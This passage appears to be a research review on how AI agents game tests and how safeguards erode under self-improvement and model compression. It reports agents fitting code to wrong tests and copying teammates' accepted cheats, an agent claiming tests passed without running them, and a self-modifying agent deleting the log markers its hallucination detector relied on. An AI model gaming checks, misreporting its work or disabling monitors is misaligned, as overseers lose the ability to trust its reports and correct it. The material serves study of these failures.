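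Gemini also deleted the test script in 3.4% of the puzzles with sound tests, but only after its solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues suggest that training taught it to clean up its own temporary files. These deletions didn't raise the score. They are closer to the removal of clutter described earlier, since a test that has just passed looks unnecessary even though it could still catch later mistakes.

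### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so one agent's cheating can influence the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used the model gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles whose tests contained one wrong expected value. They were instructed not to change or bypass the tests or fit code to test inputs, and to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

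Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the increase from 7% came from a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents without teammates to cheat. To measure the influence of teammates more directly, Vaid planted records that differed only in how many accepted cheats they contained. With gpt-5.6-luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats and 96% when it contained one. The rate rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra.

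Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if the record hadn't already marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

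Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission and a method. Every correct program failed the wrong test, so the teammate's code showed the other agents how to pass it. The record contained code, so the cheating that spread was probably mostly code fitted to the wrong test rather than deleted tests. Claude Opus 5.5 again behaved differently from the other models, reporting the wrong test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

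### No faked passes in 504 steps

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) compared four coding agents and found much less tampering in tasks that agents could solve. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model added features to small web applications. They edited test files in 445 of the 504 steps analyzed, as expected, because the tasks asked for new tests.

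Dhuri checked each step for assertions removed from existing tests, added skip markers, and test suites that passed even though the original tests failed. Dhuri found no cases of the last two, but the agents removed 101 lines of assertions across 45 steps. They may have replaced some of these with equivalent checks, or the new features may have made them obsolete, so the count doesn't measure how much protection the projects lost.

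Dhuri's results most likely differ from those of the other experiments because the agents could succeed without cheating. Before Dhuri added a file of extra rules, the agents passed an average of 98.2% of the hidden tests, so they seldom had a failing test to get rid of. In Vaid's experiments and in Ozer and Nti's, every correct program failed. The results from Gabor and colleagues support this explanation, because the same three agents cheated far more often when the tests were unsound. Dhuri's agents also worked alone and saw no accepted cheats.

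The choice of models may also have contributed. Codex CLI ran gpt-6.1-sol and Gemini CLI ran mainly Gemini 3.8 Flash, both newer than the OpenAI and Google models that Ozer and Nti tested. Finding no cases in 504 steps also doesn't rule out a low rate. If the steps were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. But the steps came from 168 series of three linked steps, and counting each series once raises that limit to about 1.8%.

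Ordinary software projects probably fall between these two settings. Most tasks have an honest solution, but agents sometimes face a bug they can't fix or a test that is wrong, and the experiments suggest that they are most likely to cheat in those cases.

### An agent that removed its own log markers

A log can also keep an optimizer from getting a higher score. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying agent mentioned earlier, tests each new version of its code. In one experiment, its developers used it to reduce a kind of hallucination in which the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. This sometimes happened when the agent's history grew long. In one case, the model reported that a set of tests had passed without running them.

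To detect this, the developers' harness added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the detector flagged the text as an imitated tool call. Each new version of the agent attempted three programming tasks and received a score from 0 to 2, with higher scores for fewer hallucinations and more consistent tool use.

One version reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, although it had been told not to change them. Without them, the detector could no longer recognize an imitation, but the model could still invent tool results. Another version reduced the hallucinations without disabling the detector and scored 1.67. An acceptance gate that used only the score would therefore have selected the version with the disabled detector.

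The change could easily pass for refactoring. The new code still recorded each tool's name, input and result, and a comment described the change as a move to a structured format. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have had to know that the detector depended on the old markers.

The developers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. But hiding the code doesn't remove the incentive, because any version without the markers gets a better hallucination score, whatever the reason for the change. This is a single case with an older model, so it can't show how often such changes happen.

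### Tests that can't catch a broken function

An agent can also leave a project poorly protected without deleting anything, because the tests it writes may repeat its own misunderstanding and miss the resulting mistakes. When Dhuri gave Codex CLI a file of extra rules, the agent applied one of them more broadly than the tasks required. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although its program failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests passed because they used the same interpretation. Dhuri considers that interpretation defensible given the wording of the rules, so this is a misunderstanding and not an attempt to cheat.

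Another reason is that the assertions may be too weak. In the test-writing tasks of *SWE Atlas*, the graders check an agent's new tests by replacing the code under test with a stub that does nothing. Vera-Pérez and colleagues checked existing tests in much the same way. *SWE Atlas* found that leading models often wrote extensive tests that still passed with the stub in place.

In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming email. It used two messages that had already been read, so the function had nothing to do. Its test checked that the function returned 0, made no calls to the mail server and left both messages in place. The test still passed when the graders replaced the whole function with a line that returns 0. The reference solution used unread messages that the function should mark as read, delete or move, so its tests failed when the function stopped working.

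Agents in *SWE Atlas* mostly tested what a function should do, and rarely tested what it shouldn't do or what should stay unchanged. Tests of a safeguard often need to check those last two. Stronger models wrote fewer but more precise tests. Still, the best performer on the test-writing tasks, GPT-5.4 in Codex, succeeded on 44% of them, where success required, among other things, covering all the required cases.

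## Overlapping safeguards: deletions that cause no visible harm

A safeguard can be truly redundant when an optimizer deletes it and still be needed later, if the safeguard that covers for it fails or conditions change. Even a test that checks for the right harm on the right cases will find almost nothing wrong with such a deletion.

Engineers overlap safeguards on purpose, a strategy they call defense in depth. Suppose a harm gets through only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the harm gets through one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar calculation for AI safety techniques and notes that it assumes independence. If one cause disables all three, the harm can get through as often as one time in ten.

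The overlap also hides the loss of a safeguard. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that people may not notice when one of several redundant defenses is breached, because the breach has no immediate, visible effect. Under steady pressure to cut costs, he argued, the defenses are likely to degenerate. Rasmussen pointed to court reports on accidents such as the Bhopal chemical disaster and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. In the ferry case, people in different departments had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to save money or time locally, and none could see the state of the other defenses. The failures weren't independent, because the same pressure contributed to all of them.

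An acceptance gate can apply the same kind of pressure automatically, one change at a time.

### Counting how many safeguards can go

So and colleagues, who named masked deletions, put numbers on this loss. For a set T of safeguards, the harm rate h(T) is the share of runs that end in harm when only the safeguards in T are present. They set the accepted limit at 0.05 and call T protected if h(T) is no higher than that. The margin of a protected set is then

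m(T) = the smallest number of safeguards whose removal from T brings h above 0.05

Take two safeguards, A and B, against the same harm.

| Safeguards present | Harm rate | Protected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | yes | 2 |
| A alone | 0.02 | yes | 1 |
| B alone | 0.03 | yes | 1 |
| Neither | 0.40 | no | n/a |

Deleting B raises the harm rate from 0.01 to 0.02, still far below the limit. This deletion is masked because the system is protected both before and after it, but the margin falls from 2 to 1. Deleting A as well multiplies the harm rate by 20.

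Measuring harm after the first deletion gives little warning. With A alone, at most 2% of runs can show a harm that the two safeguards together would have prevented. If a gate compares both versions on four tasks that invite the harm, the chance that such a case appears is at most 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). A much larger audit would turn up some cases, but it would also correctly show that the harm rate is within the limit. Someone would have to remove A too and measure again to discover that the margin has shrunk.

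### Four written rules against one harm

In October 2026, So and colleagues measured harm for every combination of four written rules in each of two simulated environments. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, an agent carries out errands using notes that contain login credentials. Some tasks are traps in which the note for the app the agent needs contains another user's working credentials. A program, not a language model, checks whether the agent uses them.

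The rules overlap. One labels each note with its owner's name. Another tells the agent to use a noted credential only if it matches the requester's own, a third tells it to check the account after logging in, and a fourth forbids acting with anyone else's credentials. These are the harm rates with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model:

| Rules present | Harm rate on trap tasks |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.0% |
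| Owner labels only | 0.0% |
| Credential matching only | 0.8% |
| General ban only | 16.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

Either owner labels or credential matching is enough on its own. Without either, the other two rules let through 5.8%, just above the limit, so a harness with four rules has a margin of only 2. The audit counts the account check itself as misuse because the agent makes it while logged in with the wrong credentials. If the audit didn't count that check, the margin would be 3.

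The second environment, OpsSim, is a simulated operations service in which an agent clears out stale files and locks. Its traps include a suggested shortcut that would also delete something still in use. Under the four rules, the agent must stay within the request, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only when it needs them, and do a trial run before any broad deletion.

So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops, most of them eight rounds long. In 393 of these, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen rule each round. The gate ran the old and new harnesses on the same batch, usually 40 tasks including about four traps, then kept or rejected the deletion. They compared ten gate rules.

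### Deletions that pass by luck and deletions that pay

A gate that looks only at task success responds to a masked deletion through its effect on that score. Let g be the average gain in success per task, σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a task, and n the number of tasks:

z = g√n ÷ σ

A simple gate keeps any change that increases the number of tasks solved in the batch. It accepts the deletion with probability of about Φ(z), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A stricter gate requires a gain that would arise by luck at most 5% of the time. It accepts the deletion with probability of about Φ(z − 1.645).

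If a rule has no effect on the score, deleting it gives g = 0. The simple gate then accepts the deletion about half the time, or somewhat less because it rejects ties, and the significance test accepts it about 5% of the time. So and colleagues call these chance acceptances "drift", a term borrowed from population genetics. They use "selection" for cases where the deletion truly raises the score, as in the earlier example of the agent that stops asking file owners for permission.

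The two call for opposite precautions. Suppose deleting a rule raises success by 0.05 per task and σ is 0.5.

| Tasks in the batch | z | Simple gate accepts | Significance test accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.63 | 74% | 16% |
| 400 | 2.00 | 98% | 64% |

Running the significance test on ten times as many tasks makes the rule four times as likely to be deleted, because a real gain is easier to detect in a larger batch.

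Designers of self-improving agents still have good reasons to want larger batches. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops with a simple gate and found that the final score on the tasks used for selection exceeded accuracy on fresh tasks by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) likewise attributes bad acceptances to small samples and to reusing the same validation data. Both works address whether a gain is real, which is the right question about drift but doesn't help with a rule whose deletion brings a real gain.

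### What the loops did to the rules

In AppWorld, the rules barely lowered DeepSeek's performance, so most of the acceptances were due to chance. The simple gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, and the significance test accepted 4%. Five of the six harnesses that went through the simple gate ended up unprotected, four of them with no rules left. None of the six that went through the significance test ended up unprotected. The deletions didn't improve performance either. The simple gate's final harnesses solved 35.8% of fresh ordinary tasks, compared with 40.0% for the original.

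Gates that ignored harm accepted 32 deletions that left the harness protected. Across the 114 trap tasks in the batches for those decisions, the new version never caused a harm that the old one had avoided, so the batches gave no warning.

The significance test that provided this protection also rejected most improvements. An edit that raised the true success rate by 7.5 points passed it only 8% of the time, while the simple gate accepted the same edit 96% of the time. The protection also weakens over time, because each round is another chance for a deletion to pass by luck. Chaining the predicted acceptance rates over more rounds, the researchers project a 19% chance of an unprotected harness after 64 rounds and 77% after 200.

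When agents in OpsSim had only three steps, DeepSeek completed 30% of ordinary requests with all four rules and 100% with none. Under the significance test, 7 of 12 harnesses became unprotected, compared with 11 of 12 under the simple gate. With a fourth step, the rules no longer reduced completion, and the counts fell to 2 and 5 of 12, respectively.

The researchers also made the simulated owner fail to reply on some tasks, to vary how much the rule about asking the owner lowered task success. When the rule lowered success by 15 points, all six harnesses stayed protected under the significance test with 20-task batches, and none did with 40-task batches. When it lowered success by about 3 points, all six stayed protected with 40-task batches, but only one did with 120-task batches. The 120-task batches drew repeatedly from a pool of 60 ordinary tasks, which makes the evidence look stronger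 than it is. Counting each task once would have reversed some of the acceptances. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

### Audits that prevent harm and still lose the margin

A gate can require more than a better score. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) adds a cap on complexity to preserve an agent's ability to learn from limited data, while So and colleagues add checks for harm. The table compares four gates in AppWorld, with six loops per gate. The original harness had a margin of 2.

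| Gate | Unprotected harnesses | Average final margin | Credential misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gate | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Simple gate that rejects new harm on the batch's trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Simple gate with 120 audit runs per new harness | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Significance test, no harm check | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The large audit kept every harness within the harm limit, as intended. But five of its six final harnesses had a margin of 1, so one more deletion could leave them unprotected. The significance test did not measure harm, but it preserved more of the overlap between safeguards because it accepted so few changes of any kind.

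Large audits work well where safeguards don't overlap. In a version of OpsSim where exactly one rule blocked each of four kinds of trap, the large audit rejected all 23 deletions that had passed the simple gate and kept every rule. Checking only the traps in each batch was much less effective and left five of six harnesses unprotected, because a batch of about four traps often contained none of the kind that the deleted rule blocked. A small audit can therefore miss the deletion of even a safeguard without a backup, for the same reason that 500 random inputs usually include none that need a guard used once in 10,000 inputs.

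When safeguards overlap, a larger audit of the new harness doesn't solve the problem, because the harness does behave safely in the audit. Freezing the text of the rules preserved more of the overlap, as did requiring each new version to stay safe when any one rule is removed.

### When a weaker model takes over

The last column of the table shows what losing this margin can lead to. An operator may keep a harness but change the model, perhaps because the provider releases an update or because a cheaper model will do. In one loop, the gate checked every trap task in its batches and accepted three deletions, leaving only the credential-matching rule. With that harness, DeepSeek misused credentials in only 2.5% of runs. Qwen3-30B, a smaller and weaker model, misused them in 57.5% of runs, up from 0% with all four rules.

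DeepSeek could rely on either owner labels or credential matching, so each was redundant while the other remained. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the labels. With harnesses that kept the labels and at least one other rule, it misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs. With the labels alone, it did so in 9 of 40, and without them in 89 of 200. Changing the model acted like a single cause that disables several safeguards at once, which multiplying their failure rates doesn't account for.

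Lost margin led to a lot of harm only with models that were bad at the task, which operators seem least likely to use. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so a basic test of its usefulness would probably have ruled it out. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol could do the work. With these two models, among harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek, those from the other gates led to misuse only 2.5 percentage points more often than those from the significance test. A model could be good at the work and still depend on a different rule, but the study found no strong example.

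The margin also predicts a new model's behavior only roughly. With Qwen3-30B, a harness with only owner labels was much safer than one with only credential matching, although both had a margin of 1.

### Rules kept word for word

Planted deletions show how a gate responds, but a real optimizer writes its own changes. So and colleagues therefore ran GEPA, an existing optimizer that has a language model read the results of a few tasks and rewrite part of a prompt. GEPA keeps a rewrite if it beats its parent on four tasks, and at the end returns the version that scores best on a separate validation set. The researchers ran it three times on AppWorld, with task success as the only score and DeepSeek as both agent and rewriter.

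GEPA kept 33 of 181 valid rewrites. Its validation scores rose by as much as 22 points, but on new ordinary tasks the final harnesses solved 35% to 45%, close to the original's 40%. This looks like drift, yet all three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word.

Two of the three harnesses nonetheless led to misuse under Qwen3-30B, in 2 of 40 runs for one and 5 of 40 for the other, compared with none of 80 for the original. GEPA had changed only these two, since the third optimization run returned the original harness. In both, GEPA had rewritten the template for the notes. The line that recorded a credential now also included an order, which in one harness read "Use these exact credentials to authenticate". DeepSeek still followed the credential rules and misused nothing, but Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, sometimes followed the order.

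GEPA hadn't deleted a safeguard, so counting the remaining rules would not have revealed the problem. A language-model judge also missed it, marking every rule in both harnesses as intact. The same judge flagged 17 other rewrites for weakening a check, but the researchers read them and found that only two did, while most of the rest made the check stricter. The 5 harmful runs involved only 3 of 20 tasks, and the increase could be due to chance when counted by task.

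In another 18 loops, DeepSeek proposed its own edits after the researchers asked it to make the harness cheaper. It seldom deleted a rule and more often loosened the check inside one. One rewrite told the agent to check the account after login only when it was unsure who owned the note, which leaves out cases where the agent is confidently wrong. With that rule alone, misuse reached 63%, compared with 38% for the original wording. The gates accepted ten edits to safety text in these loops, seven of which relaxed a check. On fresh tasks, the ten edits raised success by an average of 7.5 points. Most of these edits produced real savings, so a better test of the gain wouldn't have stopped them.

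### How far these results reach

So and colleagues planted the deletions in 393 of their 411 loops, so the results show how gates handle such proposals, but not how often optimizers in real use make them. They studied two environments, each with one kind of harm. Rules that required extra steps were at a disadvantage mainly under a tight three-step limit, which the researchers chose to create that pressure.

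The researchers registered 177 predictions before seeing the relevant results. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, and the rest held in part or couldn't be scored. Seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims held. None of the misses reversed a claim, but three effects were smaller than predicted, two were larger, and two gates that checked for harm did worse than expected. The broad pattern is therefore better supported than any particular number. The researchers had also expected selection in AppWorld, and turned to drift as the explanation when the selection effect failed to appear in a second sample.

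Masked deletions also matter less when a model would have avoided the harm anyway. In a simulated customer-service test, the researchers deleted the instruction to get confirmation before making changes, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. No gate could have detected that deletion, and it would matter only if DeepSeek were replaced by a model that doesn't ask without being told to.

### A check that became necessary later

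A change in the outside world can have the same effect as a change of model. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with small programs that check for permission before every protected action, then had language models edit them to run more efficiently. One natural edit is to store the answer and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. As long as permission can't change without a new version number, the extra checks are redundant, and the more efficient program passes every test.

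After four rounds of editing, the researchers made permission also depend on something outside the token, such as a grant that someone else could withdraw without changing the version number. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 then took unauthorized actions. The programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by refusing permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder still worked. The original programs all worked too, because they still checked permission.

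No test could have caught this before the change, when nothing was wrong. New tests revealed it afterward, but the unsafe program sometimes kept running. Some self-improving systems keep an archive of earlier versions with their scores and pick the version with the best score. In 22 of 48 further histories, the old scores kept an unsafe program in first place, although each of those archives also contained a correct one. When the researchers refreshed the scores and continued the search, all 48 histories ended with a program that passed the updated tests. Three of those programs still took unauthorized actions when events occurred in new combinations. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, also warns about old scores after an operator tightens safety rules.

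The same result could also occur without any change in the conditions. Some systems keep running the current program whenever they reject every proposed replacement, even if the current program has also failed the tests.

The study's results suggest that such savings can sometimes be safe. In its main experiment, systems that fully tested every new version, or returned to an earlier version that still passed, ended with correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43% on average. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which might exceed the savings if a program runs only briefly.

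### Safe separately, unsafe together

A system that improves itself can also undo a safeguard by adding a part, without changing the safeguard itself. In *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), personal assistants rewrote their own instructions, memory procedures or tools while doing ordinary tasks, and were then tested on later ones. They completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that hadn't changed themselves, but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. One assistant had built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Others had come to treat urgency, or the reuse of an earlier workflow, as permission to skip a confirmation.

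The contrast between 316 and zero exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged copy passed and the changed one failed. Across all the test versions they tried during the search, the changed assistants failed 32% and the unchanged ones 24%. This is a fairer comparison, though it still comes from a search for failures.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe procedures, and 15 repeated the harm in a later session with only harmless requests. Some of the original tasks were malicious, however, so the result concerns how harm persists after someone requests it.

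In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of non-malicious updates that were each safe alone but unsafe together. In their example, a rule lets an authorized group use a set of bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the set. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the new account, but together they do. The researchers found 43 such pairs across three benchmarks, making up 1.5% of the eligible pairs in the largest set and 14% and 18% in the smaller ones. They also found 18 groups of three updates that were unsafe together, even though each update and each pair was safe.

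Masked deletions have the same structure, since each can be harmless until another is made. The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. If a harness has three kinds of component and each has ten possible states, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 combinations that draw on at least two kinds. Adding one more state to any component adds 120 combinations.

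## Keeping safety behavior when a model is compressed

Developers have four main ways to preserve a model's refusals when they compress it. They can exempt the parts that seem to produce refusals from compression, make safety part of what the compression tool optimizes, repair the compressed model or change how it runs, or train the original model so that its refusals depend less on a few parts. These approaches rest on different assumptions about which parts of a model produce refusals, and most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 20 billion weights.

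### Exempting parts when a prompt looks harmful

Dynamic pruning chooses which parts of a model to skip while the model is running, based on the prompts it has just received. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, extended a method of this kind called Probe Pruning. It runs a few tokens from the prompts some layers ahead and scores each channel, meaning one input to a layer together with the weights that read it:

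score of channel k = √ Σᵢ (wᵢₖ² × ‖xₖ‖²)²

Here wᵢₖ is the weight from channel k to output i, and ‖xₖ‖² is the sum of the channel's squared values. Like Wanda's score, this one is low for a channel that the current text hardly activates.

Patel and colleagues added a gate that uses a record of how active each channel was on harmful and on harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The gate measures whether the activity pattern on new prompts is closer to the harmful record or the harmless one. If it is closer to the harmful record, the method keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, whatever their scores. (The published inequality describes the opposite case, probably because of a misprint.) For example, with 1,000 channels and 30% pruning, the method keeps 700 channels. In the harmful case, 300 of them are the channels most active on harmful prompts, and the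 other 400 are the remaining channels with the highest scores.

At 30% pruning, the gate raised the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 38% to 57% in the model that gained most. The paper reports this relative gain as a 50% improvement. The relative gains in the other two models were 37% and 13%. The researchers also varied the amount of pruning in two models, and the gated version refused more often for the same amount of computation. With the gate, Llama-2-7B reached a 50% refusal rate at 10.3 billion operations per token, fewer than it needed without the gate.

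The gate gave only partial protection. Judged against the unpruned model's behavior, Llama-2-7B's accuracy in deciding what to refuse was 74% with the gate and 62% without it. The method is also based on the assumption that channels active on harmful prompts help produce refusals, but some may only respond to the topic. A harmful prompt that doesn't resemble the recorded ones may not trigger the gate.

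### Adding safety to the quantization target

Quantization tools are usually designed to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes this target for copies that use 4 bits for both their weights and their internal values. The method transforms the weights before rounding them and applies the reverse transformation to the inputs. For example, multiplying a weight by 4 and dividing its input by 4 leaves their product unchanged but alters the rounding. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.1. Multiplying it by 4 first gives 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, equivalent to an original weight of 0.125.

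The method searches for the transformation with the lowest loss:

loss = D(fine-tuned ‖ copy) − α × D(pretrained ‖ copy)

D is the same measure of difference between next-token probabilities as in the distillation loss. The first term pulls the copy toward the fine-tuned model, which has had safety training. It covers the 500 tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns the highest probabilities. The second term has a minus sign, so it pushes the copy away from the pretrained model, which has had no safety training. It covers the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

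Suppose the only possible next tokens after a harmful request are "Sorry" and "Sure". The fine-tuned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 80%, and the pretrained model gives it 30%.

| Copy's probability for "Sorry" | D from fine-tuned model | D from pretrained model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.58 | −0.44 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 1.03 | −0.73 |

The loss is lower at 80% than at 60%, as intended, but it is lower still at 90%. Minimizing it can therefore make a copy refuse more than the original does. The paper's appendix states that with α = 1 and no restriction on tokens, the loss is lowest when the copy matches the fine-tuned model exactly, but in this example it is still lower at 90% than at 80%. In practice, the copy has limited room to overshoot, since the transformation changes only the rounding errors. But when Wee and colleagues used the whole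 vocabulary with α = 1, perplexity rose to about 69,000, compared with 8.43 for the restricted version.

The method calibrates on 128 passages from Wikipedia and needs no harmful prompts. It therefore relies on safety training having changed the model's predictions for encyclopedia text in ways that also matter for refusals. These are the scores on SafetyBench, which tests whether a model answers questions about safety correctly:

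| Model | Before quantization | Best earlier method | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The new loss recovered about half of what LLaMA-3.1 had lost but only a tenth of what Qwen2 had lost. LLaMA-3.1 may have gained more partly because the researchers compared settings on that model using the same benchmark, where the other settings scored between 57.0 and 59.7. Knowing the right answer to a safety question is also different from refusing a harmful request, though Qwen2 also did best with the new loss on a test of harmful requests. The method adds little time. Quantizing LLaMA-2-7B took 26 minutes on one GPU instead of 22, and the quantized model ran no slower.

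### Repairing the copy or changing how it runs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repaired the safety behavior of quantized copies of models in *Q-resafe*. They sent each prompt to both the original model and the copy, marked the original's reply as the better one, and used direct preference optimization to train the copy to favor it. They updated only the weights that scored highest on |weight × gradient|, where the gradient measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the model's prediction of a reply. They repeated the scoring during training and rounded the updates to the copy's quantized format.

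The original Llama-2-7B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests, while a 4-bit copy complied with 42.2%. The result of repairing the copy depended on how many weights the researchers updated.

| Share of weights updated | Harmful compliance | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | n/a |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Most of this damage may have come from fine-tuning rather than rounding. QLoRA, the quantization method with a matching figure, also fine-tunes the model, and its 8-bit copy complied with 41.7% of requests, almost as many as its 4-bit copy. The repair may therefore have mainly undone the effects of fine-tuning.

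For copies made with AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues skipped the repair training and kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. If they used their default share of 60%, the weights would average 11.2 bits each, and 60% of the space that 4-bit rounding saves would be lost.

Operators can also leave the weights alone and change how the model runs. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues developed SafeStart for mixture-of-experts models. It runs all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, then fewer after that. They tested it on 889 harmful requests not used to design it. Running fewer experts throughout had raised the rate of harmful answers by 21.4, 5.8 and 10.3 points in the three affected models. With SafeStart, the increases were 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points.

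SafeStart kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed when the server handled 8 or 32 requests together. In a simulation of live traffic with Qwen1.5-MoE, it kept 60% to 65%. It doesn't help if the choice between complying and refusing comes after the protected tokens. With a jailbreak that dictated the opening words of the reply, Ling-lite's rate of harmful answers rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 without it.

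For a rounded key-value cache, Xu and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing a fix:

1. Round one layer's cache at a time and count the lost refusals on at least 50 prompts.
2. Count the layers that cause substantial losses on their own.
3. At the most sensitive layer, measure how much of the loss disappears when each channel has its own scale.
4. Keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits if separate scales help little, use finer scales if they help a lot, and combine the two in between or when many layers are sensitive.

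In practice, the finer scales cover groups of 64 channels. This table gives the share of refusals that turned into compliance under each fix:

| Model and cache precision | No fix | First two layers at 16 bits | One scale per 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

The fix that worked for Qwen did little for Gemma, and the one that worked for Gemma did little for Qwen. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model, and most fixes enlarge the cache by 3% to 7%. Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits, which enlarged its cache by 47%. The researchers' rule for choosing a fix calls for combining both fixes for Yi-1.5-9B and Mixtral, but they used only the finer scales, so the results don't establish that the rule as written picks the best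 fix.

*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) describes a related repair for systems that convert a long text into a compact internal form before the model reads it. This conversion reduced refusals, and adding a refusal signal to the compact form restored them.

### Spreading refusal across the model

Developers can train a model to refuse without the parts that normally produce refusals, instead of protecting those parts. In *Addition by Subtraction* (November 2026), Dashtbani and Dmitrienko looked for neurons that respond differently to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They selected the 1% with the largest differences, disabled them, and repeated the search four times. They then re-enabled all the selected neurons and trained the model to prefer safe replies while disabling the neurons again in stages, starting with the most important. By the end, the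 model had to refuse without any of them. They then switched all the neurons back on.

To test the result, they ran a new search for safety neurons on the trained model and disabled the neurons it found. A scoring model rated the replies to 313 harmful requests from 0 (refusal or no useful help) to 1. Under this attack, Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 0.71 before the training to 0.23 after it, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 0.81 to 0.11.

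Two control runs with Gemma suggest that disabling the right neurons mattered. The same preference training reduced the score only to 0.52 with no neurons disabled and to 0.50 with random neurons disabled. Disabling all the safety neurons at once reduced it to 0.38, so the gradual schedule also helped.

The training also weakened other attacks, including ordinary jailbreaks. General test scores fell by at most 3.7 points. But Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested only deliberate attacks, not routine pruning or quantization, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way keeps more of its refusals when compressed.

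### Protecting a few parts or relying on more of them

Protecting a small set of parts makes sense if refusal depends on few weights and a score can identify them. Spreading refusal across more weights also assumes that current models depend on few, but treats this as a weakness to remove. *Mask2Shield* (2026) lists other training methods that strengthen, relearn or freeze the parts involved.

The evidence supports only part of the shared assumption. Wei and colleagues destroyed refusal by deleting less than 3% of the weights, which showed that the model needed those weights to refuse, but not that they were enough. In the *Q-resafe* tests, updating the top 20% of weights undid about 70% of the damage, and a nearly complete repair required updating 60%.

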